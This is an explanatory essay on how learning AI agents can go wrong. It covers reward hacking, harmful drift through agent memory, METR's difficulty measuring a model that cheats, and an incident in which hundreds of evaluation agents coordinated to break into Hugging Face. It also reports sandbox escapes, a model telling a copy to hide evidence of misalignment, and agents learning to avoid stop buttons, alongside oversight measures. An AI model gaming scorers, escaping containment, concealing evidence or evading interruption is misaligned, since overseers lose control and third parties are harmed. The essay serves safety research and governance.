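The original model hard-coded 31.5 percent of its answers when given the sentence, so the token left little of the behaviour for a user to trigger. The token worked much less well on a Gemma model, which still hard-coded 73.7 percent of its answers when given the sentence. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it, and an attacker with access to the weights could recover part of it in some models. Both versions of the remedy also included clean examples, so the sentence does not account for all of the improvement.

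These models learned by imitation. Africa and Holmes cite work in which inoculation gave only partial protection when models learned hacks through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has nonetheless used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

A sentence in the prompt protects only the training that its developer controls. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to inoculate a model in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and every run was worse than every run without the documents. The model's stated opinion of hacking was thus a poor guide to how more training would change it. Other documents, which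 linked reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning, changed what the model learned. Jose and Stastny infer that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one. However, the documents were few compared with the model's earlier training data, and a larger set might work better.

### Harm with unchanged weights

An agent that learns only through notes doesn't have its weights changed by a flawed reward, but it can still learn the wrong thing from its notes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself, without an attacker or deliberately harmful training data. The paper studies how this happens through changes to the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

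On the memory route, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies for fixing bugs. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code, with those strategies in its input. On the workflow route, a search program tried 20 revisions of the way another agent solves coding problems and kept the one that scored best. Both agents faced the same test of harmful requests before and after. A success means that the agent produced the harmful code. All figures are percentages:

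| | Before | After | After, with a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

Neither agent's weights changed. In the best workflow, which looked harmless, the agent wrote three solutions and then combined them or chose among them. The agent favored detailed solutions in the final step, and for a harmful request the most detailed solution was often the most harmful. The memory result is harder to explain. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without reflecting on it, so they told the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules. This restored only part of its caution. They compared an agent with notes to one without, so some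 of the change may come from having a lot of text about programming in the input, regardless of what the text said.

Notes can also record a flawed reward. In a simulation of customer service, an agent handled 100 rounds of requests and stored the customers' ratings. Its behaviour was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers rose sharply. The rating was a grounded reward of the kind Silver and Sutton favour, but it did not reflect the interests of the company paying for the refunds.

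Shao and colleagues tested seven leading models in 40 cases like this, from sales to medicine. In one, the agent's memories showed that past patients had rated reassurance highly, and it told someone with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that put past ratings ahead of the user's or company's interests in over 60 percent of cases. None of the seven did so without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories by hand to suggest the wrong lesson, so the figure measures how readily models follow misleading experience, not how often they would accumulate it in real use.

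Agents that made their own tools wrote programs for harmless jobs and later reused them on tasks where security mattered. On average, 65.5 percent of these later tasks ended unsafely. Agents also accepted programs from the internet that had malicious code hidden in them. The most careful model refused 7.3 percent of these programs, and 69 percent when Shao and colleagues told it to check for safety first.

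Agents can also learn through changes to the model's weights. Models that trained on problems they had written themselves became less safe, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. This decline was gradual, whereas a single rating was enough to disrupt the customer service agent's behavior. A later round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.8 percent, still below its rate before it trained on its own problems.

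For a company that rents a model, the memory results matter most. A safety test of Qwen3-Coder before it had any notes would have found almost nothing wrong, and the company would have been using the same weights that passed.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

Cheating also makes it hard to tell what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take a person from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

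When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means that the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task had ruled out. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depends on how METR counts such attempts:

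| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | Beyond what the test can measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The 30 percent figure is too low if the model could have solved any of the four honestly, and the 70 percent figure is too high if it could not have solved all four. Excluding the four is also unreliable when the model cheats mainly on the hardest tasks, because those tasks are needed to find the limit of its ability. When METR excluded cheating attempts, it had no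 data left for several of its most informative long tasks, and it does not consider its estimates under any of the three rules robust.

When the reward is flawed, a score that climbs over a hundred tasks may mean that an agent learning from experience is getting better at the work or that it is getting better at passing without doing the work.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, each agent's task is to attack a piece of practice software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked.

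Some of the tasks had no honest solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked in the specified way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93 percent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

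The agents had found a way to produce their flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. METR's investigators think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so the agents could fool it, and only secondarily a search for answers. OpenAI says the agents' motive was to look up solutions, though it also reports that many continued for days after they had the right flag. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the evaluation. When agents tampered with records, their target was always the automatic scorer, and METR found no case in which an agent's written reasoning said the purpose was to deceive people.

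The effort was pointless, because the agents were pursuing a reward rule they had inferred from a paper, while OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. Turner argues that training strengthens habits and does not produce agents that seek reward for its own sake. Agents that spend days studying a scorer look more like reward seekers than we would expect if he were right. But they don't fully fit the opposite account either, because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent that maximised its own score would not do. Many of the tasks were also impossible, so the agents often had no honest way to succeed.

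OpenAI has some evidence that training contributed to what happened in July. It reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that helped produce the research model and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed". Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during a training run, and OpenAI believes they grew out of exercises in which agents were meant to cooperate.

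This evidence shows that the habits appeared in training before they appeared in the incident, but not how much of the incident would have happened without them. OpenAI could test this by repeating the training without rewarding the probing and giving both models the same impossible tasks, but its account describes no such comparison. METR's investigation didn't cover the origin of the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

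Circumstances also mattered. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt that ChatGPT customers get. The agents in July had neither, and they had very large budgets and no approved way to give up on an impossible task. They also learned from each other, through text because this was an evaluation and not a training run. The message board worked like a shared experience store, where a new agent could read within minutes what others had taken days to discover. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, although a few refused.

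METR's account is limited because its team had six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The team also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR says it caught errors in this analysis and cannot rule out that the model misled the team.

### How much can developers train away?

Developers' first defence is to close the loopholes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during training, even though the environments had been checked beforehand. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests, and another contained the accepted repair in the project's history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that attacked each environment. The developers repaired what it found and repeated the process until it found nothing more. Jose and Stastny's results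 with a repaired environment suggest that closing loopholes also prevents wider misalignment. But a hack agent can only show that an environment is safe from agents about as capable as itself, and the model in training is meant to become more capable.

OpenAI, which paused some of its training after the incident, is also changing what it rewards. New graders score how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and give credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. If this works, an agent facing one of the 198 tasks would have a better option than attacking the scorer. But a model might also learn to get this credit by declaring difficult tasks broken.

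Most evidence that cheating is uncommon in everyday use comes from the companies themselves. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 mentions "instances of the model cheating on tasks". The hundredfold reduction is more encouraging, but it comes from one kind of test. Even a rare behaviour would turn up at the scale of that evaluation, for which OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If one in a thousand had looked for a way to cheat and left its findings where others could read them, the rest could have started cheating without being inclined to look for a way themselves.

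Low cheating rates are also hard to interpret because they include only detected cheating. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since a developer that catches and reports obvious misbehaviour would probably notice worse. METR could become more worried if the next models appeared much better behaved. OpenAI had told it about incidents that included a model telling another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment, so an apparent improvement could give the false reassurance that Byrnes warned about.

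## Can people inspect and correct an agent that keeps learning?

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol at least applied to a model with fixed weights. If an agent keeps learning after release, its test results apply to an earlier version. A coding agent that passes its safety tests in January may by June have five months of notes or different weights. The January result is still good evidence about the agent as it was then, but customers in June are using a changed agent.

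*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers lose a "last-mover advantage" when an agent keeps learning after release. Developers currently train a model, add safety training, test the result and release it, so they make the last changes to it. If the agent then learns at work, its experience can undo what they did. For example, developers can leave material about weapons out of the training data, but the agent may pick it up later. A malicious user could also supply the material in small pieces, none of which looks suspicious.

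Testing an agent with an invented memory of the right length may not be realistic, because the entries in a real memory depend on one another. For example, an agent may try a shortcut in March, get praise for it in April and build a routine around it in May. The post expresses doubt that developers can imitate months of such history before release.

### Three ways an agent's goals might change

The LessWrong post describes three ways that learning after release could change what an agent pursues. The best documented is learning from experience that nobody has selected. Before release, a developer can remove a training environment that rewards cheating, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever work customers give it. The post compares this with human jobs, in which people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. Researchers have seen narrow versions of this in agents.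 Composer learned from live use to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and a simulated customer service agent in the misevolution study learned to hand out refunds to get high ratings. Each agent found a bad way to do one job, but neither case shows an agent acquiring a new goal and pursuing it in other tasks.

An agent's values may also change through reflection. An agent that is supposed to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where it can't be both, and it may decide that one always outranks the other. A change of belief can also change values. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that a person's identity over time consists only in psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. A chatbot loses such conclusions when the session ends, but an agent with a memory can save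 them and act on them for months. Some results could be good, such as concern for animals, and others terrible. The post supports this route with arguments and human examples but no recorded case in a working agent, and it acknowledges that several researchers disagree about what would set off such a change.

Goals could also spread through shared memory. The post cites an argument by Alex Mallen that some values are especially likely to spread because they give an agent a reason to influence later agents. Chatbot characters have already spread indirectly, by persuading users to post prompts that recreated them in other chats. In the Hugging Face incident, agents passed each other methods and plans directly. The spread of a lasting goal from one agent's memory to another's is still a prediction.

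### Readable changes and opaque ones

How serious these routes are depends on the kind of update. The LessWrong post calls an agent's updates unbounded if they can take it arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. Updates are legible if people can read what the agent has learned. Suppose a coding agent has fixed weights and a file of at most 50 lessons. A person can read the whole file in a few minutes and restore the tested agent by deleting it. If the agent has instead been adjusting all its weights for months, its updates are neither bounded nor legible.

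Many designs fall between these extremes. Adding a small set of weights to a frozen model limits the change, but the added weights are hard to read. People can read individual entries in a text store, but without a size limit it may grow too large for anyone to have time to read it all. Text also poses its own risk because files are easy to copy. An agent could pass on everything it has learned by giving its notes to another model, without stealing any weights.

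Readable memory may also limit what an agent can achieve. Some people expect readable memory to be enough for most office work, but Byrnes, quoted in the post, thinks that inventing new fields of knowledge would require continual changes to the weights, if language models can do it at all. If he is right, companies will be most tempted to use opaque weight updates for the most valuable work, such as cancer research. According to the post, they will probably keep such agents mostly in-house and release tested snapshots to the public, unless competition from open models pushes them to release more.

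### Why a stop button can teach the wrong lesson

The most basic correction is to stop the agent, but a learning agent may learn from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry in a box from outside for a reward of 1. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather have the boxes carried in. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off button.

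Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat a press of the button as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and not as an event in the world. Whether the robot then learns the right thing depends on its learning rule. Two classic rules estimate the value of each action by adding its reward to a discounted value for the next step:

- Q-learning uses r + g·(value of the best next action).
- Sarsa uses r + g·(value of the next action the agent actually takes).

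Suppose going outside earns 0, carrying in the box on the next step earns 1, and g is 0.9. In the rain, the button forces the robot to shut down, which earns 0. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, carrying in the box, even when the button prevents it. It therefore values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which beats 0.6 for staying in, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, including the shutdowns, and gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it use the action the robot would have chosen without the button.

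They prove that Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa end up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. The proof has demanding conditions:

- The reward is correct to begin with.
- The number of situations is finite, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every situation.
- The button sometimes fails. If it worked every time, the robot would never find out what carrying a box in the rain is worth.

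Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the agent ignores the button with probability c/ln t after t steps. With c = 1, it ignores 14 percent of presses after 1,000 steps and 7 percent after a million. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the agent less opportunity to explore.

Orseau and Armstrong also extend a weaker form of the result to an ideal planner in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. They leave open whether it extends to methods that adjust the policy directly, such as PPO and GRPO. Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at a task, and a supervisor stops two of them because the agent is about to delete a database. Both score 0, so GRPO makes everything in those attempts less likely. The agent may learn to leave databases alone, or to delete them when the supervisor isn't looking. Discarding the stopped attempts is no safer,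 because the agent could learn to get itself stopped when it expects to fail. Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls, and its Composer model learned to break a call whenever it expected to fail.

Interrupting learning agents safely is harder when there are several of them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the aim as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions. But if a person keeps stopping one robot in a certain aisle, a second robot that nobody has ever stopped may start to avoid that aisle.

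The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's note *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents the result as a new approach to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. The result covers only part of that property. An agent that expects no more interruptions has no reason to disable the button or to protect it, so it might cut the button's cable if the cable were in its way. The agent also learns nothing from the interruption itself. Someone who pulls a robot back from a cliff probably wants it to avoid cliffs in future, but has to teach it that separately, for instance through the reward.

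### What five safeguards catch

Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has already learned. Developers have several ways to find or undo a bad change:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Saved versions and rollback | A harmful change that someone has noticed | Loses good lessons learned since; can't undo actions in the world |
| Limits on change | Large drift, even if nobody has recognised it as harmful | Blocks useful learning; lets small harmful changes through |
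| Repeated testing | Changed behaviour, whether it comes from weights or notes | Computing and time; misses rare behaviour and behaviour that the agent hides |
| Readable memory | A bad lesson before the agent acts on it | Reading time, perhaps ability; misses lessons that look harmless |
| Review before sharing | The spread of a bad lesson to other agents | Delay and reviewers' time; doesn't help the agent that wrote the lesson |

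Rollback has to restore earlier notes as well as earlier weights, since old weights with the same bad notes may misbehave in the same way. If someone discovers in week 30 that a lesson from week 10 was harmful, going back to week 9 also discards everything else the agent learned in those 21 weeks. If the lessons are stored as text, they can delete only the harmful one, but any lessons the agent derived from it will remain unless the store records where each came from.

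A limit on change should apply to an agent's total change from the version that developers tested. If it applies only to the change from the previous version, many small permitted steps can add up to a large change. Tests should also compare each new version with the tested one. Suppose each update makes an agent 0.2 percentage points less honest, too little for a test to detect. After 50 updates, the agent is 10 points less honest, though every version looked as good as the one before.

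Repeated testing takes many tasks when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an update makes an agent leak customer data in one task out of 1,000. A test of 300 tasks has a 26 percent chance of revealing a leak, and it takes about 3,000 tasks to raise the chance to 95 percent. Repeating the larger test every day for a year takes about 1.1 million tasks. If a thousand customers' agents each keep their own notes, there are a thousand different systems to test. The LessWrong post suggests that some companies may test agents without any accumulated memory and hope that the results also hold for agents with it. The post expresses cautious optimism that this would be good enough for agents with limited, text-based updates.

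Reviewing every lesson before agents share it would also take many people. If 10,000 agents each propose five lessons a day, and a person can judge one lesson a minute for eight hours, the company needs about 104 reviewers. Another AI system could do most of the reviewing, but it may miss the same errors as the agents. Reviewing only the lessons that many agents will read would take far fewer people and still guard against the most widespread errors.

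The post also suggests adding a little safety training to each update, for example before a daily release. That could counteract drift from unidentified causes, though developers would still need tests to tell whether it was working.

### Pauses and safety cases

The strongest agents still do most of their learning inside companies, before release, and that stage also proved hard to control in 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training and tightened its controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the extra computing during development is 20 percent.

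On September 20, a research model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

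Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said it made the decision independently of any safety incident, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch.

During its September pause, OpenAI proposed a more regular form of control. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea earlier, and would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation.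 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team explains how it will train for good behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. A colleague writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, an urgent alert that nobody acknowledges in time pauses training automatically.
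5. If someone finds a flaw that undermines the case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause by running experiments that change or leave out parts of the training, and OpenAI would publish the findings. These experiments could provide the comparison that the Hugging Face investigations lacked.

Under the guidelines, developers should also keep a model's written reasoning hidden from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a grader penalised the sentence "I will read the hidden tests", the model could learn to read the tests without writing the sentence, and monitors would lose their best warning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning before release, so they would not apply to an agent that learns while a customer is using it.

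The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that completing it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants an attempt to do harm to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it, because good containment could otherwise hide a growing problem with the model's behaviour. Everyone with a veto also has a conflict of interest, because they work for a company that loses money when training stops.

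OpenAI did accept such a loss that month when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been less honest than its predecessor about its actions and had sometimes done things users had not authorised.

### After the September pause

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. After the July incident, it had reduced its models' connections but kept some, such as those to services for logging in and recording measurements. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI had its own agents attack those services, they found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) adds that the agents found ways to escape from virtual machines and to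 communicate between supposedly separate tasks. METR and Redwood Research then found several more weaknesses. The earlier containment was evidently much weaker than OpenAI had believed, and a search by agents can't rule out weaknesses that a more capable model would find.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job involving agents must be linked to an approved safety case and must get Control Room's permission whenever it needs output from a model. The output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests. The check is in the software that runs the models, so it works even when a researcher's code is faulty. Whether models learn to avoid these stops will depend on how training treats an interrupted attempt.

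OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring. In the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the designers already knew what that attack looked like.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that, given the current state of alignment research and internet security, the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. This conflicts with Silver and Sutton's proposal for agents that learn from the real world throughout their lives. Such agents would be training while connected to the systems that OpenAI now isolates its models from.

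On November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI argued that the rules should bind every company, partly because its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also miss what an agent with fixed weights learns through its notes, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could fail to count much of what an agent gains from experience.

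David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, thinks the company still takes too little care as it moves from launch to launch. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he wants AI companies to have layers of backup like those in nuclear plants, so that one human error can't cause a disaster.

### Rules for systems that change after approval

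Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. Suppose a hiring program learns from managers' decisions, but managers interview only the people it ranks highly. The program will get no evidence that it ranked any of the others too low, and its early biases will shape its later training data. The provider must remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

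A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, and Article 43(4) requires another after a "substantial modification". A change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The hiring program could therefore update itself every month within stated limits, but a change outside them could require a new assessment.

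Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices, and Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. For a program that detects strokes in brain scans, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the updated program finds at least as many strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Changes that follow the authorised plan don't need a new application, but other significant changes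 may need one.

Both systems let a product improve without a new approval for each change, and both work best when the provider can say in advance what will change and how to measure it. A provider can do that for a program that reads scans. But a general office agent might learn accounting from one customer and negotiation from the next, and no plan could list in advance everything it will learn. The provider could still limit what the agent may do, whatever it learns.

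General-purpose models are subject to separate EU duties. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities. A model that changed every five hours, as Composer can, would go through almost 900 versions between six-monthly reviews. The duty to revise after a change would then matter far more than the scheduled review, and OpenAI could meet it only by testing continually.

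### Could learning make agents safer, and should people control their goals?

Silver and Sutton expect a learning agent to correct itself when its behaviour worries people. The LessWrong post also describes practical advantages. Developers could retrain an agent soon after it misbehaves, which might work better than adding another instruction to its prompt. Monitors could read the agent's memory as well as its current reasoning. An honest agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better than a model that has lost the record of them.

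These advantages depend on corrections lasting and on the agent learning the intended lesson from them. According to the post, methods that teach an agent new skills may not work as well for its values. Because the agent learns from experience, a careless customer or a badly chosen reward can also change it. Adaptive agents would be safer only if good corrections reached them faster than bad lessons, and nobody has measured this over months of real use.

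Sutton goes further and thinks trying to control AI's goals is a mistake. In talks in 2025, he compared calls for central control of AI with calls for central control of people, and said both come from fear. He prefers decentralised cooperation, in which agents with different goals find ways to work together, as people do through trade. His position has some merit because whoever sets the goals of very powerful systems would hold a great deal of power. Altman and Brockman also worry about concentrated power, and see commercial competition as one protection against it.

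But human cooperation depends partly on a rough balance of power. People keep agreements because they need each other and because others can punish them if they don't. An agent far more capable than everyone else might have neither reason to keep them. Thousands of copies of one model with a shared memory are also a poor example of decentralisation, since they have the same faults and learn the same lessons. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents cooperated without central direction to attack a company. According to Anews, Altman and Brockman would prefer no superintelligence if building it meant people lost control of their future.

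Sutton's argument is also stronger against dictating an agent's goals than against keeping the means to stop it. An employer doesn't choose an employee's goals in life but can still cancel the employee's access to the company's bank account. Rollback and stop buttons give people similar protection against an agent whose goals they didn't choose, as long as the agent hasn't learned to get around these controls.
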